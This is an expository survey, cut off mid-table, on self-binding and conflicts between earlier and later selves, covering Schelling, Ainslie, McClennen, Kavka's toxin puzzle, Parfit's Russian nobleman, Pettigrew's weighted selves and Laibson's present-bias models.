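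Schelling's selves alternate, whereas Strotz's follow one another and never return. The self that wants to smoke is in charge after dinner, the self that worries about its lungs the next morning, and each cares what happens during the other's turn. A change in preferences doesn't produce this conflict by itself. A traveller who expects to want a late film will normally ask for a hotel room with a television, because they already care about satisfying that later preference. Schelling, with the same expectation, would ask for a room without one, and would even pay extra to have the set disconnected.

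Schelling began with a scene from a film of *Moby Dick* in which sailors hold Captain Ahab down while the blacksmith cauterises the stump of his leg. Ahab begs them to stop, even though he knows what will happen if the wound is left untreated. Schelling at first thought this was an easy case, because anyone who cared about Ahab would hold him down and Ahab would thank them later.

On reflection, Schelling no longer thought that Ahab's thanks proved much. The Ahab who gives them is no longer in pain, and he might want to take them back if he learned that his other leg needed the same treatment. A calm adviser is in no better position to judge, since he isn't about to be burned. Schelling compared the problem to deciding whether one person's pain outweighs another person's life, and concluded that he couldn't settle it for himself any more than he could for two other people. He still sided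 with the Ahab who wants to live, but admitted that he was taking sides.

He suspected himself of the same bias in milder cases. He was awake when he argued that people who refuse to get out of bed should be made to, and "the self that might prefer bed goes unrepresented." Helpers also have interests of their own, since most of us would rather live with someone who is sober, whichever self we think is the real one.

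Elster had suggested that the self with the better claim to be authentic is the one that plans ahead and tries to constrain the other, which typically thinks only about the present episode. This works for the drinker who hands over the car keys. But it would also favour a person with anorexia who carefully arranges her life so that her hungry self can't eat. Most of us would side with the hungry self, so skill at strategy seems to be poor evidence of better values.

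Schelling came to think that the search for an authentic self might be a mistake. He imagined a patient who begs every night to be allowed to die, and is relieved every day that nobody listened. The night self may be in agony that the day self forgets, or it may be in a gloom that will lift at dawn. If both selves are authentic, the doctor has to be fair to two parties with opposite needs instead of working out which one is the impostor.

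Schelling described American law as mostly not favoring one of a person's selves over another. People could bind themselves to someone else by contract, but they couldn't require a weight-loss clinic to hold them after they asked to leave. One reason is that whoever receives a promise can release the person who made it, so people can cancel the promises they make to themselves. Enlisting in the army worked better as a way to bind oneself, because the army has its own interest in holding the recruit.

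Schelling considered letting people grant the police a permanent warrant to search their homes for cigarettes, or sign contracts from which they could not release the other party. He also saw that the worse self might use such powers to bind the better one, with Mr Hyde getting to the registry before Dr Jekyll. Someone who had sworn off tobacco might learn that they were dying of something else and want to smoke after all. He worried most that other people would extort "voluntary" vows, and cited a Los Angeles judge who had offered probation to a mother convicted of welfare fraud if she agreed to be sterilised. He favoured cautious experiments, but did not claim to know how the law could release people for good reasons without releasing them whenever they wanted.

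### Bargains between selves

Ainslie thought that people often control themselves without outside constraint, by following personal rules such as never drinking before dinner. In his account, a rule works because the person treats each choice as settling a whole series of choices.

Suppose an agent with weights of 1/(1+t) faces the choice between 16 now and 30 tomorrow, and will face it again in seven days. If it considers only today's choice, it takes the 16, because the 30 is worth 15. If one policy settles both choices, then

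taking the early reward both times = 16 + 16/8 = 18

waiting both times = 30/2 + 30/9 = 18.33

and the agent prefers to wait. Psychologists call this bundling. It works because next week's pair of rewards is still far enough away for the agent to judge it as it judged Tuesday's pair on Monday. Waiting next week is worth 1.33 units more than taking the early reward, which outweighs the 1 unit that waiting costs today.

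Bundling can't change an exponential discounter's choice, because that agent ranks every pair in the series the same way. It does help the present-biased agent with β = 0.5 and δ = 1, who values a policy of waiting at 30 and one of taking the early reward at 24. For the hyperbolic agent, the time between choices also matters. If the second choice came eleven days after the first, waiting would gain only 0.97 on the later pair, too little to make up for the loss on the first, and the agent would take the 16 both times.

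All of this depends on one policy settling both choices, but next week's self will make its own. Today's self therefore has four possible outcomes to consider:

| Today | Next week | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| Take the 16 | Wait | 19.33 |
| Wait | Wait | 18.33 |
| Take the 16 | Take the 16 | 18 |
| Wait | Take the 16 | 17 |

These payoffs have the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever next week's self does, today's self gets 1 unit more by taking the 16. Michael Bratman, a philosopher of planning and intention, objected to Ainslie that giving in today may be evidence that I will give in next week, but waiting today doesn't make me wait next week. Choosing the worse option because it would be good news about my future is like refusing to see a doctor because healthy people seldom go.

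Ainslie replied that today's choice helps to cause later choices as well as providing evidence about them, because people predict their own behaviour partly from what they have just done, and those predictions affect what they do next. A person who breaks a diet today loses confidence that they will keep to it. Next week they see little point in refusing cake for the sake of a diet they no longer expect to keep, so they eat the cake.

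This answer seems right as far as it goes, but it requires today's choice to have a large effect on later ones. Waiting today loses 1 unit, and the possible gain from waiting next week is 1.33. With only one later choice, waiting today is therefore worthwhile only if giving in would reduce the chance of waiting next week by more than 75 percentage points. If the choice will recur weekly four more times, the possible later gains total about 3.17, and a drop of 32 points in each of those weeks is enough. So rules should work best for temptations that recur often, in people who take their lapses seriously.

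An agent also has reason to look for exceptions. If it can persuade itself that today is a special occasion, it can take the 16 without expecting to do the same next week, which is the best outcome in the table. A rule such as "no alcohol" leaves less room for exceptions than "not too much alcohol", even if a little would do no harm. If the agent knows which choice will be the last, it will have no later choices to protect when it gets there, and so no motive to keep the rule. Expecting to break the rule then can remove the motive to keep it at the choice before, and so on back to the first.

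### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen defended keeping to a plan without relying on outside constraints or fear of setting a precedent. His book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) was largely about risk. Critics had argued that a person whose preferences among gambles break the standard axioms could be led through a series of attractive choices to a result that is certainly worse. McClennen answered that a resolute chooser, who keeps to a plan in this way, avoids these traps. A sophisticated chooser can also avoid them, but often has to spend resources on a constraint or give up a good option.

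Suppose an agent faces a choice between 16 and 30 units. On Monday it can take 9 units at once, or remove the 16-unit option for a fee of 1 unit, due on Tuesday. Monday's self values that fee at half a unit.

| Course of action | Value on Monday | Value on Tuesday of what lies ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Take the 9 on Monday | 9 | 0 |
| Pay to cancel the 16, then wait | 9.5 | 14 |
| Wait without paying | 10 | 15 |
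| Take the 16 on Tuesday | 8 | 16 |

A resolute agent waits without paying the fee that a sophisticated agent pays, and both of the resolute agent's selves do better. In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, McClennen (1993) similarly argues that people who share a rule have to settle for a "second best outcome" if each of them treats it only as a maxim and not as a real constraint on choice.

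The argument is strongest when every self gains, and Hammond's addict may not be such a case. If the self that has tried the drug would rather have tried it and stopped than never tried it, both selves prefer trying and stopping to abstaining. But if stopping means a miserable withdrawal, the later self may wish it had never started. The earlier self would then get its favourite outcome but leave the later self worse off than if it had abstained.

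An obvious objection applies even when both selves gain. On Tuesday the agent can take 16 or wait for something worth 15 to it, and it has already secured the advantage of having turned down the 9. The table shows that an agent is better off being one that will wait, but that doesn't give it a reason to wait once Tuesday comes.

McClennen replied that the objector assumes what is in dispute, namely that a rational agent decides on Tuesday exactly as it would if its life had begun that morning. Decision theorists call this principle separability. Agents that follow it predictably do worse, as judged by all their selves, than agents that don't, and McClennen saw no reason to treat it as a requirement of rationality. Still, the Tuesday self can agree that resolute agents do better overall and point out that it would do better still by taking the 16.

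Elster doubted that anyone could choose against their own preferences. According to Verbeek, Elster held that an agent prefers one option to another if and only if it chooses that option when offered both. On this definition, an agent that waits on Tuesday must have preferred waiting, and nobody is ever resolute. Verbeek follows the economist Amartya Sen in rejecting the definition, and treats a preference as a judgement about which option is better. People can then judge that an evening in the bar would be better and still walk home because they had decided to.

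Scott Shapiro tried to avoid the difficulty by arguing that a genuine decision removes the alternative. Once Ulysses has really decided to go home, he can no longer enter the bar, so he is not choosing against his preferences. Verbeek objects that this would be a "wonderful panacea" for weakness of will, since anyone who genuinely decided to do something would always do it. It would also make resolve another kind of precommitment, and fail to explain why someone who decides to go home but then enters the bar has done anything wrong.

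*McClennen on Resolute Choice* points out that carrying out an earlier plan also requires more basic capacities for evaluation and memory, which McClennen's account takes for granted. In practice, the agent must remember the plan and recognise that it covers today's choice. For agents that can do this, Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, thinks that paying to remove or penalise options may be "needlessly roundabout". Whether she is right depends partly on how reliable an agent's resolve is. If the agent in the table thinks there is more than a one-in-four chance that it will take the 16 after all, it should pay the fee, because relying on resolve is then worth less than 9.5.

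### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) describes a case in which resolve would be worth a great deal but is very hard to achieve. A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will detect whether you have that intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money, which will be in your account hours before you are due to drink it.

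The money is harder to win than it first appears, because if you plan to change your mind in the morning, then at midnight you don't intend to drink the toxin. The billionaire's terms exclude arrangements that would penalize you if you don't drink, such as hiring someone to kill you or signing a contract to give everything you own to a political party you dislike. They also exclude hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the facts.

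Your preferences never change in this story. You always most want the money without the illness, then the money with the illness, then neither. Cases of temptation combine the question of whether an earlier plan can give someone a reason to act with the question of what to do when their present and past selves want different things. The puzzle isolates the first question because the present and past selves agree about what they want.

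Kavka thought that you couldn't form an intention to drink the toxin just to win the money. He took an intention to be a disposition to act that rests on reasons for the act, and you have no reason to drink the toxin once you have either won the money or lost it. The money gives you a reason to intend to drink, but this doesn't help you form the intention, just as a reward for believing that the moon is made of cheese wouldn't help you believe it. He had reached a similar conclusion about deterrence, where a government may have good reason to intend to retaliate but no reason to do it when the time comes.

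*So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* names McClennen and David Gauthier as the most prominent philosophers who disagree. Gauthier, whom Mintoff quotes in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, held that it is rational to carry out a commitment if you expect your life to go better than it would have if you had made no commitment at all. Drinking the toxin passes this test, since being a millionaire who is ill for a day is better than being neither rich nor ill. Gauthier judged whole courses of action, and no one can sincerely plan to intend to drink and then not drink.

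The usual objection is that by the afternoon you can no longer affect the money, so it is irrelevant how your life compares with one in which you never made the commitment. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, argues that drinking the toxin doesn't become rational just because forming the intention was. He also denies that intending to drink amounts to promising oneself to do it. Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, also criticises Gauthier and McClennen, but he doesn't accept Kavka's conclusions without question either. Researchers on artificial agents later revived much of Gauthier's position under the name "updateless choice".

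Gauthier's test is harder to apply when preferences do change, because the agent must compare its life with and without the commitment, and the test doesn't specify which self should make the comparison. Suppose the agent can choose only between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday it values the first at 8 and the second at 10, so a commitment to wait makes things better by Monday's ranking. On Tuesday it values waiting at only 15 and would take the 16 if it were not committed, so the commitment makes things worse by Tuesday's ranking.

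In Bratman's view, people make plans because they have little time to think and need to coordinate, with others and with themselves. A plan rules some options out of consideration, and without new information there is usually no reason to reopen it. When an agent is tempted to abandon a plan, Bratman asks whether, at the plan's end, they would regret having abandoned it and be glad to have kept to it. An agent that waits for the 30 is glad on Wednesday that it did. Someone who drinks the toxin spends the evening ill and wishes they hadn't drunk it, since they would have had the money anyway. Bratman can therefore defend sticking to a plan in the face of temptation without defending drinking the toxin.

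This matches most people's judgements about both cases, but it lets whichever self looks back at the end decide. That is easy to accept for a diet, since we usually trust the person who wakes up the next morning. It is harder to accept for a plan that changes the person who carries it out, since that person may approve of the plan only because it changed them.

Richard Holton regards resolutions as intentions that people form to withstand desires they expect to have. On his view, weakness of will is giving up a resolution too readily, so an agent can be weak-willed even if it acts on its present judgement. The hyperbolic agent that resolves on Monday to wait but takes the 16 on Tuesday would count as weak-willed, although it believes on Tuesday that the 16 is better. For Holton, strength of will lies in not reconsidering. It may be rational for Ulysses to walk past the bar without reconsidering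 his resolution, even if he would rationally change his mind if he reconsidered.

If Ulysses doesn't reconsider his resolution to go home, he doesn't have to compare the two evenings, prefer the bar and go home anyway. In the toxin puzzle, a billionaire pays you if you intend at midnight to drink a toxin the next afternoon. This approach would help there only if you could be confident at midnight that you wouldn't reconsider then, with the vial in front of you and the money in the bank. People keep many resolutions out of habit, but habit is of little help with a once-in-a-lifetime offer.

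Verbeek, who builds on Bratman, looks for the reason for Ulysses's plan in the circumstances in which he makes it. Ulysses knows at five o'clock that he will later want to join his friends. He gives that preference some weight, but he doesn't trust a judgement he will make in a hurry while he can hear the singing. So at five o'clock he has a reason to settle the matter that he won't have when he reaches the bar.

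The same argument does not justify self-binding for Mark, an eleven-year-old who thinks girls are disgusting but has noticed that slightly older boys lose this opinion and can predict that he will too. He has no reason to think that he will judge badly at sixteen, only that different things will be good for him by then, so Verbeek concludes that he shouldn't bind himself to avoiding girls.

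## 1984–2026: Whose values should decide when values will change

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist, and of the man who asks her as "his corrupted later self". In middle age, he asks her to let him revoke the document.

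Ulysses faced a temptation that would soon pass, but this man has changed his mind about what matters and may never change it back. So we can't defend the young man's plan by saying that everyone will be glad of it afterwards.

### The wife's promise

The Russian could easily have abandoned a pledge to himself. The Prindle Institute (2022), an ethics centre, discusses his case alongside Bill Gates's pledge to give away his fortune, which Gates could seemingly revoke as freely as a decision to get up at six. The Russian had his wife make a promise to him, but this leaves the loophole that Schelling noticed, since the person who receives a promise can normally release the other from it. A friend who has promised never to give you cigarettes can ignore your begging because addiction clouds your judgement, but the Russian's wife lacks that reason to ignore him, since nothing clouds his judgement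 in middle age.

The wording of the promise doesn't solve the problem. Parfit imagines a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order to the contrary. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. So the wife can think she is still committed only if the man now asking is in some sense not the man she promised.

Parfit thought there was such a sense. He held that a person's identity over time consists in psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and traits of character, which can be stronger or weaker. Where they are weak enough, we may speak of an earlier and a later self. These selves can last for decades, unlike the momentary selves that economists describe. Nobody can then release the wife from her promise, just as nobody could release her from a promise to a dead friend to help his children. Parfit admits that no fixed criteria determine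 when a new self begins, and that a bank robber could not convincingly blame his self of that morning. But he thinks the wife could sincerely find it truer to say that her young husband is gone than that he has changed his mind.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that the argument uses only half of Parfit's account of promises. If only the self who received a promise can release someone from it, by the same reasoning a self can bind only itself. The arrangement fails whether or not the older man is a new self. If he is, the young man signed away somebody else's inheritance, and if he isn't, he can release his wife from her promise.

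One might answer that a gift is not a promise, because an owner who gives away land leaves his heirs with less without binding them to do anything. But the young man didn't own the estates when he signed. If he had inherited them while he was still a socialist, he could have handed them over.

Beck also points out that the wife will have changed in twenty years too, so her obligation weakens just as her husband's power to release her from it does. If his change is like a death, she is his widow and no longer the wife whose consent the document requires. The case seems to explain her loyalty better than it justifies his document. To justify the document, the young man would have to show that his values deserve priority over the older man's.

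### Timeless reasons and present ideals

The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that reasons are timeless and don't come and go with desires. *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons* (MacIntosh, 2001) sets out Nagel's argument. If only present desires gave us reasons, I could have a reason to prepare for something I know I will later have reason not to do, or no reason to prepare for something I know I will want. Nagel thought that these results were absurd and that anyone who accepted them was treating their future self as less real than their present one.

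This seems to favor the older Russian, but whether it does depends on which reasons are timeless. Nagel describes a young man who values spontaneity and frequent risks, and who expects to value security and status in twenty years. If he is sure that his future values are worthless, he can refuse to give them any weight, on the grounds that his present values hold for all times. If he instead treats both sets of values as preferences, under a higher principle that people should live in the style they choose, he has to keep open "the paths to eventual respectability". The young Russian could defend his document on the first approach but not easily on the second.

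Parfit replied that even someone who aims at timelessly valid values can act only on those he now believes to be valid. It would be irrational for him to give equal weight to ideals he thinks justified and ideals he thinks contemptible. Expecting to grow wiser does not change this, Parfit argued, because someone who can predict a particular change of mind and trusts it has in effect already changed his mind.

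The young Russian might still wonder why he should be more likely to be right now than in twenty years. Parfit took this doubt seriously but thought it proves too much, because it applies equally to the assumption that the Russian is more likely to be right than other people. He would then have to give equal weight to the values of every well-informed and rational person. No argument of this kind supports counting all of one's own past and future ideals but nobody else's.

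This is a good defence of acting on one's present ideals, but the older Russian can use it too. Each man has reason to act on the values he holds at the time, and the young man gets his way because he acts first.

If all of one's selves get equal weight, past desires count too, which has odd consequences. Parfit imagines that for fifty years his two strongest desires are that Venice be saved and that he be one of its saviours. Then a new passion replaces them. If every desire in his life counts equally, the old ones may outweigh all those he has left, in which case he ought to keep paying into the Venice fund though he will never again want to. If he may ignore them because they are past, it becomes harder to explain why he can't ignore future desires because he doesn't have them yet.

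Some philosophers give weight to past desires. Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, describes a prudent life as one that best coordinates and satisfies past, present and future desires. The forum post *What We Owe the Past* appeals to self-interest, since your present self will soon be a past self. But honouring my teenage vows doesn't cause my older self to honour the vows I make now, except perhaps by forming a habit.

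David Brink's *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality* (2010) gives one of the fullest defences of equal concern for all parts of a life. It argues that when I give something up now for a greater benefit later, I am compensated because I receive the benefit, whereas I am not compensated when the benefit goes to someone else. Brink thinks that if my ideals are going to change, I should try to achieve substantial success by both sets and avoid choices I can't reverse. The Russian might give away most of the land and keep one farm. Where no such compromise is possible, Brink would accept modest success by both sets of ideals, or a procedure such as a coin toss that gives each an equal chance, though he concedes that neither option is attractive.

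Brink counts only reasonable ideals, so a future self can't claim a share for just any desire. Brink's appeal to compensation is weaker, because it works best when the selves agree on what a benefit is. The young socialist would not regard a comfortable old age on the estate as compensation.

MacIntosh rejects timeless reasons and holds that a value can justify actions only while the agent has it. The agent's present values also determine which new values it has reason to acquire. An agent normally pursues what it values, so dropping a value makes it less likely to be achieved, and a rational agent will usually keep it. But a man who wants to be attractive to women, and knows that this desire makes him unattractive, has reason by his own standards to lose the desire.

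On this theory, it is irrational for the Russian's ideals to fade unless their fading somehow serves those ideals. That favors the young man, but it appears to give great authority to whatever values an agent happens to have first. MacIntosh doesn't require those values to be good. Mark, the eleven-year-old who wants nothing to do with girls, could best satisfy that preference by keeping it, but it would be strange to call him irrational for losing it as he grows up.

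### No special tie between selves

Brian Hedden argues in *Reasons without Persons* (2015) that what it is rational for an agent to believe or prefer at a given moment depends only on the agent's state of mind at that moment. On this view, rationality makes no demands on a person over time, and predictions about one's later self matter in the same way as predictions about other people. Part of his case comes from puzzles about identity. If a machine scanned a person's body, destroyed it and built a copy elsewhere, philosophers would disagree about whether the copy was the same person. Hedden thinks it implausible that what the copy should rationally believe depends on who is right.

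On this view, neither Russian is irrational, and neither has a duty to agree with the other. Whether the young man may restrict the older man's choices is then an ordinary ethical question, much like whether he may take a neighbour's land to give to the peasants.

Critics object that agents like this will choose sequences of actions that predictably leave them worse off. Suppose the young Russian pays a lawyer 1,000 roubles to give away the land, and the older one pays another lawyer 1,000 roubles to get it back. They end up where they started, less 2,000 roubles, and both would have preferred that neither had hired a lawyer.

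A young man who foresaw all this would avoid the first fee, so foresight prevents some of these losses, but not all of them, as Lattimore and Hutter's three-date game showed. Hedden compares such cases to a prisoner's dilemma between different people, neither of whom need be irrational. A defender of resolute choice would say that one agent ought to be able to do better than two different people.

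The objection refutes Hedden only if we assume that we should judge the rationality of the whole person, and he denies this. His view does leave us with little to say to someone who reverses their life plan every morning for reasons that seem good at the time. We can tell them that the reversals are harmful, but they will agree, and the selves who suffer the harm aren't the ones who caused it.

### Choices that change the chooser

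The Russian's ideals fade with age, but people also choose things that will change their values. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) discusses two such choices, having a child and the fanciful case of becoming a vampire. You can't know what the experience will be like until you have had it, and it may change what you care about. Someone who doesn't want children may become a parent who wouldn't give up their child for anything.

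One reply to the first difficulty is to treat it as ordinary uncertainty. If you think a new life is equally likely to be worth 4 or 20 to you once you are living it, you can value it at the average, 12. This still leaves the second difficulty, because 12 is the expected value to the person you would become, and you may not care about that value now.

Paul suggests that we choose for the sake of discovery, by asking whether we want to find out what the new life is like and who we would be in it. This avoids pretending to know what we don't. But curiosity seems a poor guide to decisions that affect other people, such as becoming a parent. Someone with good reasons not to have a child, such as being unable to look after one, doesn't lose those reasons by being curious.

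The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that a government may nudge people towards a choice if the choice will make them better off, as judged by themselves. Pettigrew's *Nudging for changing selves* (2022) takes up a worry that Paul and Sunstein later raised about this test. If the choice changes people's values, they may approve of the nudge afterwards only because it worked. Bratman's appeal to regret at the end of a plan has the same problem, and software that serves one person for years might too.

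Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, considers a case where you will prefer being single if you marry and prefer being married if you stay single. Bykvist argues that you should compare how you would feel about being married if you married with how you would feel about being single if you stayed single. Your feelings about a life you aren't leading don't matter, so you should ignore the spouse's longing for freedom and the single person's longing for marriage. You will have regrets whichever you choose, but one life may still be better than the other for the person who lives it.

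Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who deliberately try to acquire new values. For example, someone might take a course in classical music because she suspects there is something in it that she can't yet hear. Callard thinks that she acts on a reason she grasps only partly and expects to understand fully once she has changed. Her present tastes don't fully explain her choice, since the music bores her, but she still prefers becoming a music lover to becoming, say, a keen gambler.

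This is a problem for Parfit's claim that anyone who trusts a future change of mind has already made it. The student may already believe that the music is valuable, but she wants to appreciate it and can't yet. She therefore has good reason to defer to her later self without sharing its values.

But a recruit to a cult may also feel that he dimly sees something he will understand later. He can't tell from his own experience whether there is anything to understand, and his eventual conviction will be as strong as the music lover's. Callard's account also doesn't cover the Russian, who isn't trying to become a cynical landowner.

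### Weighing the selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) proposes that an agent should choose by a weighted average of the values of its past, present and future selves, a rule that covers both welcome and unwelcome changes. He first rejects several ways of avoiding the conflict between those values. One is to deny that our values really change. Another is to let the present self decide, but give it a higher-order preference for satisfying its later preferences. A third is to suppose that there is one true measure of value for all selves to use, which is close in spirit to Nagel's timeless reasons. Pettigrew, who spent a long time deciding whether to adopt a child, thinks of himself in such decisions as "a corporate entity, a collective".

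Suppose you are choosing between two jobs. Job A is worth 10 to you now and would also be worth 10 to the self who took it. Job B is worth only 6 to you now, but it would change you into someone to whom it was worth 12. Leave past selves aside, and let w be the weight of the later self and 1 − w the weight of the present one. Then

score of A = 10(1 − w) + 10w = 10

score of B = 6(1 − w) + 12w = 6 + 6w

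B is the better choice only if 6 + 6w is greater than 10, which means w is greater than two-thirds. If you care equally about both selves, B scores 9, so A is the better choice.

The weights can bring time inconsistency back. Suppose that whichever self is choosing gives itself a weight of three-quarters and the other self a quarter. You score B at 7.5 and turn it down. But if you ended up in B anyway, the self you had become would score it at 10.5 and think you had chosen well. The two selves can agree on a ranking if each self's weight stays the same no matter which of them is choosing. Lattimore and Hutter's condition for consistent discounting works in much the same way. But it is unclear what would make a self keep to weights that don't favour it, particularly if it already disagrees with the plan.

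The calculation also assumes that 12 for the later self means more than 10 for the present one. In standard decision theory, the numbers representing an agent's preferences are partly arbitrary. We can double them all or add 3 to each without changing what the agent would choose, much as we can switch between Celsius and Fahrenheit. But if we double the numbers of the self that B produces, the 12 becomes 24 and B wins whenever w is above two-ninths. If we halve them, B never wins. Adding 3 to that self's numbers raises B's score but not A's, which lowers the threshold to four-ninths.

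To fix a common scale, we would need at least two things that both selves value to the same degree, such as an hour without pain and an hour with a bad migraine. Many such things probably remain after a change of job, but very few may remain after a religious conversion, so the rule is hardest to apply where people most need advice. Still, most of us make rough comparisons between different people, such as when we decide who needs the last seat on a bus, and comparing two selves within one life should be no harder.

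A third option, C, is a treatment that would make you delighted with a life you currently think almost worthless. It is worth 2 to you now and 30 to the self it would produce.

| Option | Value to the present self | Value to the self it produces | Score with equal weights | Beats A if the later self's weight is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 10 | 10 | 10 | – |
| Job B | 6 | 12 | 9 | above 2/3 |
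| Treatment C | 2 | 30 | 16 | above 2/7 |

With equal weights, you should refuse the more interesting job and take the treatment. Any weight large enough to make B better than A also makes C better than both.

A natural repair is to give less weight to selves that are further from your present self, perhaps measured by Parfit's psychological connections. If the blissful self gets a weight of a quarter, C scores 9 and you keep job A. This matches most people's reaction, but it moves back towards letting the present self decide, because the selves who lose weight are those it has least in common with. It would also reduce the weight of the music student's later self if music changed her enough. A sufficiently blissful self could still outweigh the others at any weight above zero, so the rule probably needs a limit on how high the numbers can go.

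The problem gets worse when someone else can cause the change. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, notes that outside forces can also change our values, and that philosophers had hardly considered what this means for autonomy. If your later selves' values count, anyone who can make you easier to satisfy can also change what you ought to choose now.

### Leaving the later self room

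Other philosophers treat the relation between selves as a matter of fairness. *The Politics of the Self* compares the norms of prudence to the terms on which people get along. Adam Cureton asks what life plan a person's selves would accept if none of them knew which self it was or what it valued. He thinks they would choose the plan with the highest weighted average, provided that it gave every self a basic minimum. If that minimum is 5, his rule excludes treatment C, which gives the present self only 2, and favors job A over job B when the selves are weighted equally. But we still need a common scale to define a score of 5.

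Viganò (2023), in *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, criticises Cureton for imagining a chooser who knows, as real people don't, which selves each plan would produce. Her own theory assumes only that the later self will be an agent with some principles to act on. She argues that all of a person's selves have an equal claim to live by their own principles, and that the earlier self has more power only because it comes first. She concludes that the earlier self has a duty to preserve health, education, income, the freedom to think critically and whatever else a later self would need to pursue any set of principles.

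Joel Feinberg held that children have a right to an open future, which parents can violate by closing off important options before the child grows up. Viganò draws on this idea to give future selves a similar right, although Feinberg thought an adult's present autonomy came first. A young athlete may train for a professional career, for example, but should also get an education in case her later self wants a different life. She doesn't have to keep every option open, since that would prevent her from living by her own principles.

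An old objection to such duties is that people can't owe duties to themselves, because they could release themselves at any time. Viganò answers, following Paul Schofield, that only the later self could give the release, and it doesn't exist yet when the earlier self has to act. (In the case of Parfit's Russian wife, by contrast, the self who could have released her no longer existed.) She also denies that a self must already exist to have rights. Someone who infects you with a virus that will kill you in fifteen years has violated the right to life of a later self that doesn't exist yet.

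A harder case is Bert, a motorcyclist who refuses to wear a helmet and has an accident that turns him into a different person. If the new Bert's life is worth living, it is hard for him to complain, because without the accident he would never have existed. Viganò replies that the selves in her theory are practical rather than metaphysical, so the new Bert isn't literally a new being. This reply seems a little too convenient, since she also says that selves are distinct when their core principles change. A better reply may be that her theory concerns rights, and you can violate someone's right without making them worse off than they would have been.

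The theory fairly clearly allows the Russian to sign his land away if he keeps enough for the older man to live on, because any later self needs an adequate income but not vast estates. Leaving the older man destitute would be wrong, however good the cause. Viganò also holds that a later self with different core principles may abandon the earlier self's plans, so the older man does nothing wrong by asking for the land back.

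But the duty Viganò describes protects the later self's ability to pursue its principles, whatever they turn out to be, and does less to settle who may shape them. Instead of hiring a lawyer, the young Russian could spend the next twenty years among socialists, reading the right books and avoiding rich friends, so that the older man never wants to revoke the gift. Her theory seems to allow this as long as he remains free to think critically.

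## 1997–2016: Naive and sophisticated agents in models of present bias

While philosophers argued about which self should decide, economists tried to work out what a conflict between selves costs, and whether an agent is better off foreseeing it. Most of them used the present-biased model, in which the self at time t values its consumption c from then on at

u(c_t) + β × [δ·u(c_{t+1}) + δ²·u(c_{t+2}) + …]

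Setting β to 1 gives ordinary exponential discounting, so economists can study present bias by varying a single number.

### Illiquid assets

Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, used this objective to explain why people keep so much of their wealth in assets they can't easily spend. At the end of 1994, American households held $28.5 trillion in domestic assets, more than two-thirds of it in pensions, houses, land, private businesses and other assets that are slow or costly to sell. Like the goose that laid the golden eggs, such assets pay well over the years but badly if the owner wants everything today.

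Laibson's consumer is a sophisticated agent with two accounts that earn the same interest. It can spend money in the liquid account immediately, but money it withdraws from the illiquid account arrives a period later. Each self therefore decides how much the next self can spend beyond its wages, but cannot stop it from spending those wages. Laibson excluded contracts that would force the next self to save part of its wages. One reason was that American courts generally refuse to enforce penalties larger than the other party's loss, and the other party loses nothing when a person fails to save.

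In equilibrium, every self after the first spends all the cash it can reach. If the next self's wages will be high, the present self leaves it less liquid money to limit its spending. But the present self cannot leave less than nothing, so beyond that point spending rises with wages. In one of Laibson's examples, wages alternate predictably between high and low, and spending changes by about 4 per cent for every 10 per cent change in wages, although the consumer owns assets worth about three years' income. A time-consistent person with that much wealth would smooth their spending. The model also explains why some people spend a bonus immediately but spend almost nothing extra when their shares go up.

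How much wealth this consumer accumulates in the long run doesn't depend on β. A self that sells illiquid assets can't spend the proceeds itself, so it compares spending next period with spending later, and β applies equally to both. But if the consumer can borrow against those assets instantly, β matters again. Laibson calculated that with β at 0.6, instant credit would reduce the economy's capital from 3 years' output to 2.7. The consumer would want a one-time payment of 9 per cent of a year's output before agreeing to the change. The present self gains the freedom to spend more, but so do all the later selves it would like to restrain. (If β is close enough to zero, the present self's own splurge is worth more to it than the restraint.)

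Laibson suggested that credit cards helped lower American saving. In 1970, 16 per cent of families had a card that many shops would accept, and by 1989, 54 per cent did. Personal saving averaged 7.3 per cent of disposable income from 1946 to 1984 and 5.3 per cent over the next ten years. The timing fits his suggestion, but much else changed in the 1980s. Laibson also conceded that his model has some odd implications, including that people never save out of their wages and have nothing left in the bank after spending.

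In *Looking for Evidence of Time-Inconsistent Preferences in Asset Market Data*, Kocherlakota (2001) argued that there was still no strong evidence against time-consistent preferences. He also showed that researchers can't tell from the prices of resalable assets whether investors are time-inconsistent, so they have to look at assets that bind their owners.

### A chore and a treat

Laibson assumed that people foresee their own bias. A few years earlier, George Akerlof had explained procrastination by assuming that they don't. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) compared the two assumptions using two examples in which β is 1/2 and δ is 1.

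A cinema shows a better film on each of the next four Saturdays, and the films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to the agent. In one example, the agent has to write a report on one of these Saturdays and miss that week's film. The benefit of the report comes later and is the same whichever week the agent chooses, so it doesn't affect the choice. In the other, the agent has a coupon for one film and can't afford a second. The table gives the value of each week's film and what the agent expects to give up, or get, if it waits. The agent halves these later amounts because of its present bias.

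| Week | This week's film | Report: naive agent expects | Report: sophisticated agent expects | Coupon: naive agent expects | Coupon: sophisticated agent expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
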